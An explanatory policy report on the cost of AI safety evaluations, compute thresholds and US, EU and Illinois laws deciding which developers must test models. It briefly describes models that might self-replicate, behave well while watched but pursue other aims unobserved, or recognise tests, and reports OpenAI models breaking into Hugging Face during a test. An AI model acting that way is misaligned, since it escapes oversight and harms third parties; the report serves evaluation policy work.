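# How the cost of safety testing shapes which AI developers get tested

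## What safety testing is and who is tested today

A safety evaluation tests what harm an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or how it behaves when it could do harm. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, and a few government bodies and independent specialists run them too. Testing takes money, computing time and people with rare skills, such as virologists and security researchers. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have therefore put most safety duties on a small number of large developers, which they identify by the amount of computing used to build a model or by company size. Other developers mostly decide for themselves whether to test.

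### How developers make and release a model

The models at issue are foundation models. California's 2025 AI safety statute, Senate Bill 53, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many distinct tasks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU AI Act calls much the same thing a "general-purpose AI model". California's governor requested that report after vetoing an earlier, stricter bill.

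To train such a model, a developer passes a very large body of text, and often images and sound, through a network of numerical parameters called weights. After each batch, the developer adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the material a little better. Each arithmetic step in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOPs used in training is the model's training compute.

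A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties. American laws and bills usually set it at 10^26 operations and use "frontier model" for a general model above it. Outside the statutes, the term means one of the most capable models of its time. A chip sustaining 10^15 operations a second would need roughly 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and ten thousand such chips would need a little under four months. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models.

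Fine-tuning is further training of a model after its main training run, usually with a small fraction of the original compute. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or perform better in a field such as tax law. Other people with access to the model can fine-tune it too. Anyone who changes another developer's model is called a downstream modifier.

Most developers release a model behind an interface. The weights stay on the developer's servers and users send in requests, so the developer can filter answers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Other developers publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone can then download, run and change it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

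### What the tests look for

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds. To set a threshold, a company describes in advance an ability that would make a model seriously dangerous. It then tests whether a new model is getting close to that ability, and promises tighter security and stronger safeguards if it is. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, was the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science background make and use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Eight of the policies also named conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

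The dangers that appear most often in these policies are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. To test for biological risks, specialists may write difficult questions and compare the model's long answers with those of experts. A company may also run an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps novices with a task. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with uplift trials, a public biology benchmark, and checks of how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Cyber tests are often agent evaluations, in which the model uses tools to work through a task in many steps, such as breaking into a computer that the testers have set up as a target.

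Some policies also include tests for loss of control and deception. A model might copy itself to other servers and earn the money to keep itself running. It might also appear to share its developers' aims while they are watching but pursue other aims when unobserved. Deception is hard to test for, because a model that recognises the test can behave well during it.

The policies cover quite different risks. In METR's comparison, Meta's and G42's covered only biological or chemical threats and cyberattacks. Cohere's covered risks such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory output. Two companies can therefore both truthfully report a safety evaluation after testing for almost entirely different things.

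They may also have put different amounts of effort into looking. Elicitation means using prompts, tools or extra training to get a model to show its full ability in a test. Without it, a tester may record a refusal or a clumsy attempt and wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability. Seven of the twelve policies committed the company to elicitation. Government testers have a more direct way to deal with refusals. According to NIST (2026), the US standards agency, developers frequently give its testing centre models with safeguards reduced or removed. An outsider with an ordinary account cannot test a closed model in this way.

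### Publishing, testing, outside testing and auditing

A law on AI safety can require a developer to publish a safety plan, run tests, have an outside body test the model, or have an outside body audit its paperwork to check whether it has followed its plan and the law. People often use "independent evaluator" for any outside body that tests models or checks a developer's safety practices, so readers can't tell from the term alone which of these jobs the body has done.

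Most current laws require a published plan. California places its heavier duties on the "large frontier developer", a company that has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the statute defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

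The statute prescribes no particular test and no passing mark. In its analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. A large developer must comply with its own framework and may not make materially false statements about it, so it has to run any test the framework promises, but it decides what to promise. A frontier developer below the revenue line does not have to write a framework. Its report on a new model covers such things as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses, and it could complete the report without running any safety tests.

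According to the committee, an earlier version of California's bill required independent audits from 2030 and covered some models below the compute threshold, but legislators removed both provisions in response to opposition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that the state's vetoed 2024 bill would also have required annual outside audits. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was removed during months of negotiation with heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

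Illinois kept the audit requirement in the law its governor signed in July 2026. From January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York imposes this duty. Under the Senate text of May, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the text does not require the auditor to test the model. A company could presumably pass by faithfully following a thin framework.

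The EU comes closer to a real duty to test. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. A code of practice sets out the details for companies that sign it. According to *AI Audits*, an undated memo, the report that signatories prepare on each model includes evaluations by independent outsiders.

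Starting with a publication requirement is defensible. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) supports mandatory transparency on the grounds that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Bommasani and colleagues add that a rigorous science of AI evaluation does not yet exist, which would make it hard to write good tests into a statute. Even supporters of the California law consider its publication requirement incomplete. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the law into practice, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the state still needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. Until it has one, the law can fully cover a developer whose model nobody has tested well.

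### Who is tested in late 2026

The US federal government does not regulate the development of frontier models, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes, so testing there depends largely on agreements. A few large laboratories test their own models and then let outsiders test them on negotiated terms, sometimes allowing an evaluator's staff to work inside the company.

The main federal tester is a centre in the Commerce Department, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as of May 2026. That month Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. It had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). These five companies do not include Meta, Amazon or Nvidia, which all appear in METR's list of companies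 with safety policies, so the article slightly overstates the coverage when it describes the five as every major American frontier laboratory.

The arrangements have kept changing since. In June an executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By November the testing centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about its independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

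Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests American models before release, but its access has proved fragile. The Trump administration at one point asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share unreleased models with the institute. It had reversed that request by October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

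In early December, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the published wording, which is that the auditor will "monitor model safety". That could mean running tests or reading documents.

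Outside testers generally work alongside a company's own team. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that they can complement but not replace internal safety work, because internal staff know their systems best. This is probably right about large laboratories. If so for smaller firms too, a firm with no internal safety team cannot rely on outside testers alone.

### Coverage and three other developers

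In this report, coverage means the share of models capable of serious harm that competent testers have examined. Suppose ten such models exist, the law applies to the makers of six, and competent testers have examined four of those six and none of the rest. Coverage is then 40 percent, regardless of how many models the law reaches. In practice nobody can calculate coverage exactly, because the usual way to find out whether a model can cause serious harm is to test it.

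Three kinds of developer are easy to overlook. The first is a small laboratory that trains its own general model with fewer than 10^26 operations and earns a few million dollars a year. It sells access through an interface, so it can withdraw the model at any time. It may know its own system very well, but it probably employs nobody who could judge whether an answer about a virus is dangerous. California's law does not require it to test its model or publish anything.

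Open-weight developers train capable models and publish the weights. They may be large or small companies, and may be far outside the reach of American or European regulators. The timing of tests matters more for these developers, because a test that finds a problem a week after release is too late to keep the weights from spreading. But any competent evaluator with enough computing power can download the model and test it without permission.

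The third is a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. For example, it might train an open-weight model further on chemistry papers for customers in the drug industry. Any tests the original developer ran were on the model before this further training, which may have added knowledge or made the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The company may not have checked for either change. The Illinois amendment does not hold the original developer responsible for a version modified by an unaffiliated company, and it treats that company as a frontier developer only if the company itself meets the definition.

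A universal duty to test would cover all three, but the expense could drive the small laboratory and the fine-tuning company out of business, or stop them from starting. A duty confined to large firms would spare them that expense, but a dangerous model from any of the three may then reach the public untested. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators wrote of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also acknowledged that those companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed. The law does not require anyone to test those models in the meantime, so it is unclear how the state would learn that they had come to pose such a risk.

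## What a safety evaluation costs

Testing one model for dangerous abilities might cost about $10,000 or more than $2 million. Most of the difference comes from paying people. Automated tasks are often cheap to run, even on the most capable models, but expert time, new test questions and trials with human volunteers are expensive.

### One-off and recurring costs

The bill has six parts, and most of them combine a one-off cost with one that returns for each new model.

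| Part of the bill | One-off cost | Recurring cost for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Test design | Writing tasks and measuring how well human experts do on them | Replacing tasks that have become too easy or have leaked |
| Model usage | None | Every attempt at every task |
| Elicitation | Building software that gives a model its tools | Adapting prompts, tools and extra training to the new model |
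| Expert staff | Working out how someone could cause harm | Probing the model, reading transcripts, judging results |
| Human trials | Study design, ethics approval, laboratory set-up | Participants' time, if the previous result no longer applies |
| Secure facilities | Building isolated computers or a laboratory | Running and monitoring them |

Test design can cost as much as a large experiment. METR (2026) estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions about laboratory work with viruses, cost $0.4 million to create, and that LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology research, cost $2.9 million. Testers can reuse the questions on any number of models, but can use them to rule out danger only while models do worse than the experts. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on the virology test in early 2025, and METR notes that models now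 seem to pass most new benchmarks within months.

Cyber tests have a similar problem. Chris Canal, who runs the model evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, one that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about these flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten such tasks would therefore cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran a model on them.

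### The formula for model usage

Developers charge for the use of a model by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The basic formula is:

> Usage cost = tasks × repeats × tokens per attempt × price per token

Here, an attempt is one try at one task, and a pass is one attempt at every task in a test. Input and output tokens have different prices, so *AI Agent Systems* (2026) calculates the cost of an attempt as input tokens times the input price, plus output tokens times the output price. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model.

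Most of the tokens in an agent evaluation are input, because an agent works in steps and the software sends the model the whole history so far at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the transcript after 100 steps is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about five million input tokens. Providers reduce the cost by caching (storing) the history they have already processed and charging much less to read it again. Cached input for Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal input price.

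Caching can cut the cost of an evaluation several-fold. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model used 1.68 billion input tokens and 54.3 million output tokens on the evaluator's collection of general benchmarks. At list prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, that comes to about $19,500. The 90 percent caching discount, if applied to every input token, would have cut the total to about $4,400.

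### Measured costs of agent benchmarks

The most detailed public cost figures for agent tests come from capability benchmarks, which measure how useful a model is. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The attempts cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each, and used roughly 115,000 tokens each on average. The team left out cybersecurity, and none of the nine benchmarks tests for dangerous abilities.

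The costs behind that average vary enormously. GAIA, one of the nine, consists of questions that need both web searches and reasoning. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one pass of GAIA cost from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it. The top figure leaves out caching discounts. Eight passes at that price would cost about $22,600. Most agents cost much less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found from the leaderboard's later records that the median agent cost roughly $800 for one pass of eight benchmarks combined.

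The software around the model, called a scaffold, controls what tools the model has, how much history it is given and when it stops. Exgentic, a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups, found that costs varied 33-fold on identical tasks. The choice of model affects cost about as much. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on 555 business software tasks, a pass cost $4.77 with GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 80.7 percent, and $191 with Claude Opus 5, which scored 82.7 percent. Both benchmarks also measure capability rather than safety.

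Tests of whether a model can do AI research are closer to safety work, because several developers treat automated AI research as a danger in itself. METR's RE-Bench gives an agent up to eight hours on powerful chips for each of seven research engineering problems. Renting the chips for one pass costs $140 to $840. PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce twenty machine-learning papers from scratch. One pass costs about $9,500, including $1,320 for grading by an AI model.

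### What a real cyber test costs

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 report from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives one of the few public prices for an actual safety test. Attempts at AISI's private cyber tasks, each limited to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The security company Irregular ran similar tests, and its most expensive attempts cost nearly $100.

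A later AISI paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), describes the institute's test suite as 71 tasks in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. With five attempts at each task, the suite requires 355 attempts, which would cost about $3,550 at $10 per attempt or about $21,300 at $60. The $10 average came from only some of the tasks, so the lower total is rough.

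AISI also has a longer exercise called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester*, a blog post that draws on the institute's paper, reports that Claude Opus 4.6's best attempt cost about $80 and took about ten hours. The model used 100 million tokens and completed 22 steps. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which later finished the exercise, cost five times as much per token, so an attempt using the same number of tokens would have cost about $400.

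These prices are modest for a government or a large company, but some easy ways to save money spoil the result. One is to set a low token limit. Agents solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the institute raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a skilled human would need, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimated that the best models could reliably do cyber tasks that would take a person about two hours with 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours with 50 million.

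More tokens do not improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the models McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving within the usual limit. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. Large limits seem to help when an agent can check its own work, as in hacking, where it can try an exploit and see whether it succeeds. Tests of hacking ability therefore probably need large limits, which raise testers' costs.

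Testers can also save money by running each task fewer times, but they are then more likely to miss rare successes. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran the same agents on the same four tasks several times. In 42 percent of cases, an agent finished the task on some tries but not on others, and differences between repeated runs alone accounted for 53.9 percent of the variation in scores. For dangerous abilities, a rare success matters because an attacker can try again. If a model succeeds one time in ten, a tester who makes five attempts has a 41 percent chance of seeing a success. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes 29 attempts, which multiplies the usage bill almost sixfold.

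### Elicitation and expert time

No developer appears to have published what it spends on elicitation. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, testers try out prompts and tools, and may also keep a copy of the model that rarely refuses and has had extra training in the dangerous skill. All of this takes engineers' time, and the trial runs for each new prompt or tool add to the usage bill.

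Spending more on model usage does not guarantee better elicitation. On a web-browsing benchmark in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 to run and scored 40 percent, while another cost $171 and scored 42 percent. A tester who ran only the first would have paid about nine times as much for a slightly worse estimate of what agents can do.

Evaluators cannot buy some kinds of elicitation at any price. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on Claude Fable 5. The run cost about $2,200, the most the company had ever paid for that test, but Anthropic's safeguards sent 9 percent of the questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is a minor problem in a general knowledge test, but it could invalidate the results of a test of biological or cyber abilities, because those subjects trigger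 the safeguards. An outsider would need Anthropic's permission to test the model without them.

There are also no public prices for expert red-teaming, in which specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model. Multi-week assessments by outside organisations have no standard public price either, though their reports may describe the method in detail. Durations are easier to find. The Frontier Model Forum says developers can finish comparisons based on automated benchmarks within days. Closer tests of whether a model supplies some skill that would-be attackers lack take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying.

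Security adds a cost that is even harder to estimate. During a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so testers now have to consider whether a test itself could do damage. In October, AISI announced that it had changed the security of its own evaluations and still had work to do, but the cost of these changes is not public.

### Trials with human volunteers

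In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a biology research organisation, tested whether AI models help people with almost no laboratory experience do the kind of work involved in making a virus. It was the largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices up to that time. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and took a team of four more than a year.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. One had the internet, and the other had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safeguards switched off. The novices were paid hourly and worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The cost works out at about $12,400 for each participant,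 or $84 for each hour a participant spent in the laboratory.

Even at this cost, the trial's result was fairly uncertain. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Both numbers were far lower than the team had planned for. The team calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have been a slight hindrance or a considerable help, and telling these apart would have required more participants or easier tasks.

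Computer-based trials don't require a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. The laboratory trial tested models from the same period on different tasks and found no clear effect. A developer that ran only the computer-based trial might therefore greatly overestimate how much its model helps someone working in a laboratory.

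Even smaller laboratory trials can take months to plan and run, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. METR argues that trials with teams of experts would be harder still, because experts are harder to recruit than novices and success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure. No price for a trial with expert teams is public.

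METR's post, whose author helped to run the Active Site trial, argues that a shortage of skilled organisers is a bigger obstacle than money. Most of the cost is fixed and adding another model to a trial is straightforward, so it makes sense to test many models in one trial. METR suggests running such a trial every six months, which would cost $3.8 million a year at the price of the first, though a team could presumably reuse much of the design. A separate trial for each release would hardly be practical, since four new frontier models appeared during the first trial.

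### Dearer tests and cheaper abilities

Ben Cottier's talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes two opposing cost trends. Finding out what the newest model can do is getting more expensive, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better the more a user spends on running them. Thorough and timely evaluation may cost millions of dollars a year. Meanwhile, the price of any fixed level of ability is falling quickly. Cottier reports declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

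Prices in 2026 show both trends: each new model can cost more to test than the last, and its abilities soon become available for less. Running the full Artificial Analysis collection once cost $9,940 on Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that OpenAI's new model matched the best Anthropic model on that collection at about 40 percent of the cost per task.

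Suppose a test costs $10,000 today. If token prices fall 9-fold in a year, the same test on an equally able model will then cost about $1,100, and if they fall 900-fold, it will cost $11. But by then the newest model will need harder tasks. AISI estimates that moving from hour-long to week-long tasks raises the tokens used per attempt from millions to billions, roughly a thousandfold. That increase would far outweigh a 9-fold fall in price and about cancel a 900-fold one. Virologists' wages and laboratory rent will not fall with token prices.

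Cottier worries that skipping the expensive test leaves everyone unprepared for the cheap model that follows. An ability that costs $1,000 to draw out of the best model this year may cost a few dollars next year, when many more people can afford it. Falling costs also help developers well behind the frontier, who can run last year's tests on their own models at a fraction of last year's usage cost, provided that the tests still exist and somebody can interpret the results.

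### Short windows and usage caps

Money cannot always buy enough testing before a release. In July 2026, outside testers told Axios that developers were giving them far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one rate-limited connection to the model, and they quickly reached the limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to the arrangement being voluntary. He said evaluators depend on the companies for access and "have to stay on their good side".

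Such caps can make a thorough test impossible even when the tester can pay for it. The attempt at The Last Ones used 100 million tokens in about ten hours, so an attempt of 50 million tokens would take about five hours at the same speed. AISI's 355 attempts would take about 1,775 hours one after another. To finish in three days, a tester would have to keep 25 attempts running at once. With a cap of five at once, the attempts would take about 15 days.

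### A minimal and a thorough budget

Both budgets below are estimates for one model at Fable 5.2 prices, and assume that the tester has access to a version without safeguards. For long agent tasks, they also assume that 95 percent of tokens are cached input, 4 percent are new input and 1 percent are output, which gives an average price of $0.91 per million tokens. This is close to the $0.80 implied by the $80 attempt at The Last Ones. All hourly rates are assumptions.

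The minimal test uses questions and tasks that already exist and tries each of them once.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks | 70 tasks × 1 attempt × 2 million tokens × $0.91 per million | $127 |
| Biology questions | 500 questions × 1 attempt, each with 1,000 new input tokens and 5,000 output tokens | $104 |
| Engineer | 80 hours at $100, or one week to set up and run each test | $8,000 |
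| Biologist | 16 hours at $150 to read the answers | $2,400 |
| **Total** | | **about $10,600** |

Wages make up 98 percent of this budget, so a cheaper model would hardly lower it. The result would also be weak evidence of safety, because a model that solves 5 percent of tasks with 2 million tokens might, in AISI's example, solve 30 percent with 50 million.

The thorough test follows AISI's design for the cyber tasks and assumes that every attempt uses its full allowance of tokens.

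| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks | 71 tasks × 5 attempts × 50 million tokens × $0.91 per million | $16,153 |
| Long cyber exercise | 1 task × 5 attempts × 100 million tokens × $0.91 per million | $455 |
| AI research tasks | 7 tasks × 5 attempts × 50 million tokens × $0.91 per million, plus $840 of chip rental for each of 5 passes | $5,793 |
| Biology questions | The same 500 questions × 5 attempts | $520 |
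| Usage for elicitation | Two more rounds of the cyber tasks to try out prompts and tools | $32,305 |
| Evaluation staff | 4 people for 6 weeks, 960 hours at $100 | $96,000 |
| Expert red-teamers | 10 people for 1 week, 400 hours at $200 | $80,000 |
| **Subtotal** | | **about $231,000** |
| New test questions | METR's estimate for the virology test | $400,000 |
| Laboratory trial | The price of the Active Site trial | $1,900,000 |
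| **Total** | | **about $2.5 million** |

The total leaves out secure facilities because no public price is available for them. The laboratory trial accounts for three quarters of the total and model usage for about 2 percent. Without caching, the average token price would rise to $8.32 per million, and the usage bill would rise from about $55,000 to about $466,000.

Testing a second model would cost only the $231,000 subtotal, as long as the new questions were still hard enough and the trial's result still applied. Neither assumption would be safe for a model much more capable than the first.

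## How training compute became the legal trigger

Lawmakers wanted to base testing requirements on something a developer knows before it spends anything on safety, and most chose training compute. A law that required tests only for dangerous models would be circular, because a developer would often have to test its model to find out whether the law required testing.

### The case for compute

Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and the relationship is regular enough that researchers describe it with formulas called scaling laws. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, argues that compute is the best indicator of a model's abilities available before release. Developers have to reserve chips before training starts, so they can estimate the total in advance. Outsiders can check the figure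 too. For instance, a cloud company might be able to confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. Since compute costs money, a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford the duties attached to it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe compute as an imperfect proxy, but the Commission prefers it for now because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number. The Commission also wanted a test simple enough for the many companies that have to work out whether the AI Act applies to them.

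A chatbot and a chess program can take the same amount of compute to train, so the laws add a condition about generality. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that can only play chess or transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it.

A more serious weakness is that training compute now predicts a model's ability less well. Erben and colleagues point to models that improve by reasoning for longer when they answer, and to training on text written by other models. Efficiency alone now keeps some capable models below the legal thresholds. The study therefore recommends using a threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, rather than to track a fixed level of ability over time.

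### Two ways to estimate the total

For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute from two numbers:

> C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters in use and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or four. The formula omits some extra work on long inputs, which is usually small.

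Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

> 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

A model with 400 billion parameters and the same data needs nearly six times as much:

> 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25

The smaller model is below the EU's 10^25 threshold and would need about 24 trillion tokens of training data to cross it. The larger model is well above that threshold, but it would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the American figure of 10^26.

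N includes only the parameters in use because many large models activate only part of the network for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion parameters per token, its training compute would be 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold.

A developer can also work from its chips:

> C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

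One of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at half that speed, training took about 10^23 operations. The 400-billion-parameter model would take about 20 million chip-hours, or 84 days on 10,000 chips, using newer chips that also run at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second.

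The share of the chips' peak performance achieved in training is often the least certain number in the estimate. A developer that assumed 40 percent instead of 50 percent would report a fifth less compute for the same chip-hours. The Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A company could therefore report 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith for a model that used 1.04 × 10^25.

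Chip-hours can also be used to compare the costs of training and testing. If the newer chip rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $112 million, one of 10^25 about $11 million, and one of 10^23 about $112,000. A thorough test has a recurring cost of $231,000, which is 0.2 percent of the training cost at 10^26, 2 percent at 10^25, and about twice the training cost at 10^23. Requiring tests at the lowest threshold would therefore burden small developers very heavily. The EU requires only paperwork at that level.

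### The legal lines

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 threshold to American policy. The order required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the 10^26 threshold.

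California's SB 53 and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, define a frontier model in almost identical words. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set the same threshold nationwide. Illinois's audit requirement applies to the same category of large frontier developer. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and its implementing decree also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

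| Law or bill | Compute line | Legal status | Duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission interprets it | 10^23, for models that generate language, images or video | Duties apply since August 2025; the line itself is non-binding guidance | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
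| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents; larger companies also follow a published risk framework |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Enacted, then amended | Much the same as California; larger companies also file a disclosure statement and help pay for the regulator |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | In force | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life |
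| US FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Larger companies publish a framework and hire a yearly auditor; licensed outside bodies assess the largest |

In the American laws and the federal bill, revenue or spending lines then decide which companies carry the heavier duties.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* (2025) describes an April 2025 draft that set the EU's lower threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it to 10^23 before adopting the guidelines in July, because the example models below 10^23 came from academic groups and research nonprofits that trained them purely for research. The threshold still covers some small commercial models. One of the Commission's examples has only 1.5 billion parameters, but its developer trained it on 18 trillion tokens, which brought its training compute to about 1.7 × 10^23.

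The European Commission expects a developer to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above 10^25. A developer that expects to stay below that threshold must keep monitoring its compute in case later training takes the model past it. The American definitions also apply early, since a company becomes a frontier developer once it has begun training a model that it intends to take past 10^26.

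A model that crosses the EU line is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer can argue that, exceptionally, it does not. The developer must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model safe, because it treats safeguards as part of managing the risk. It can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk if the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

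Developers now have more reason to take these calculations seriously. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

### What counts towards the total

The formula 6ND estimates the compute for a single training run, but developers usually use much more than that. They also run experiments, generate training data with other models, abandon runs that go badly, and fine-tune the final model.

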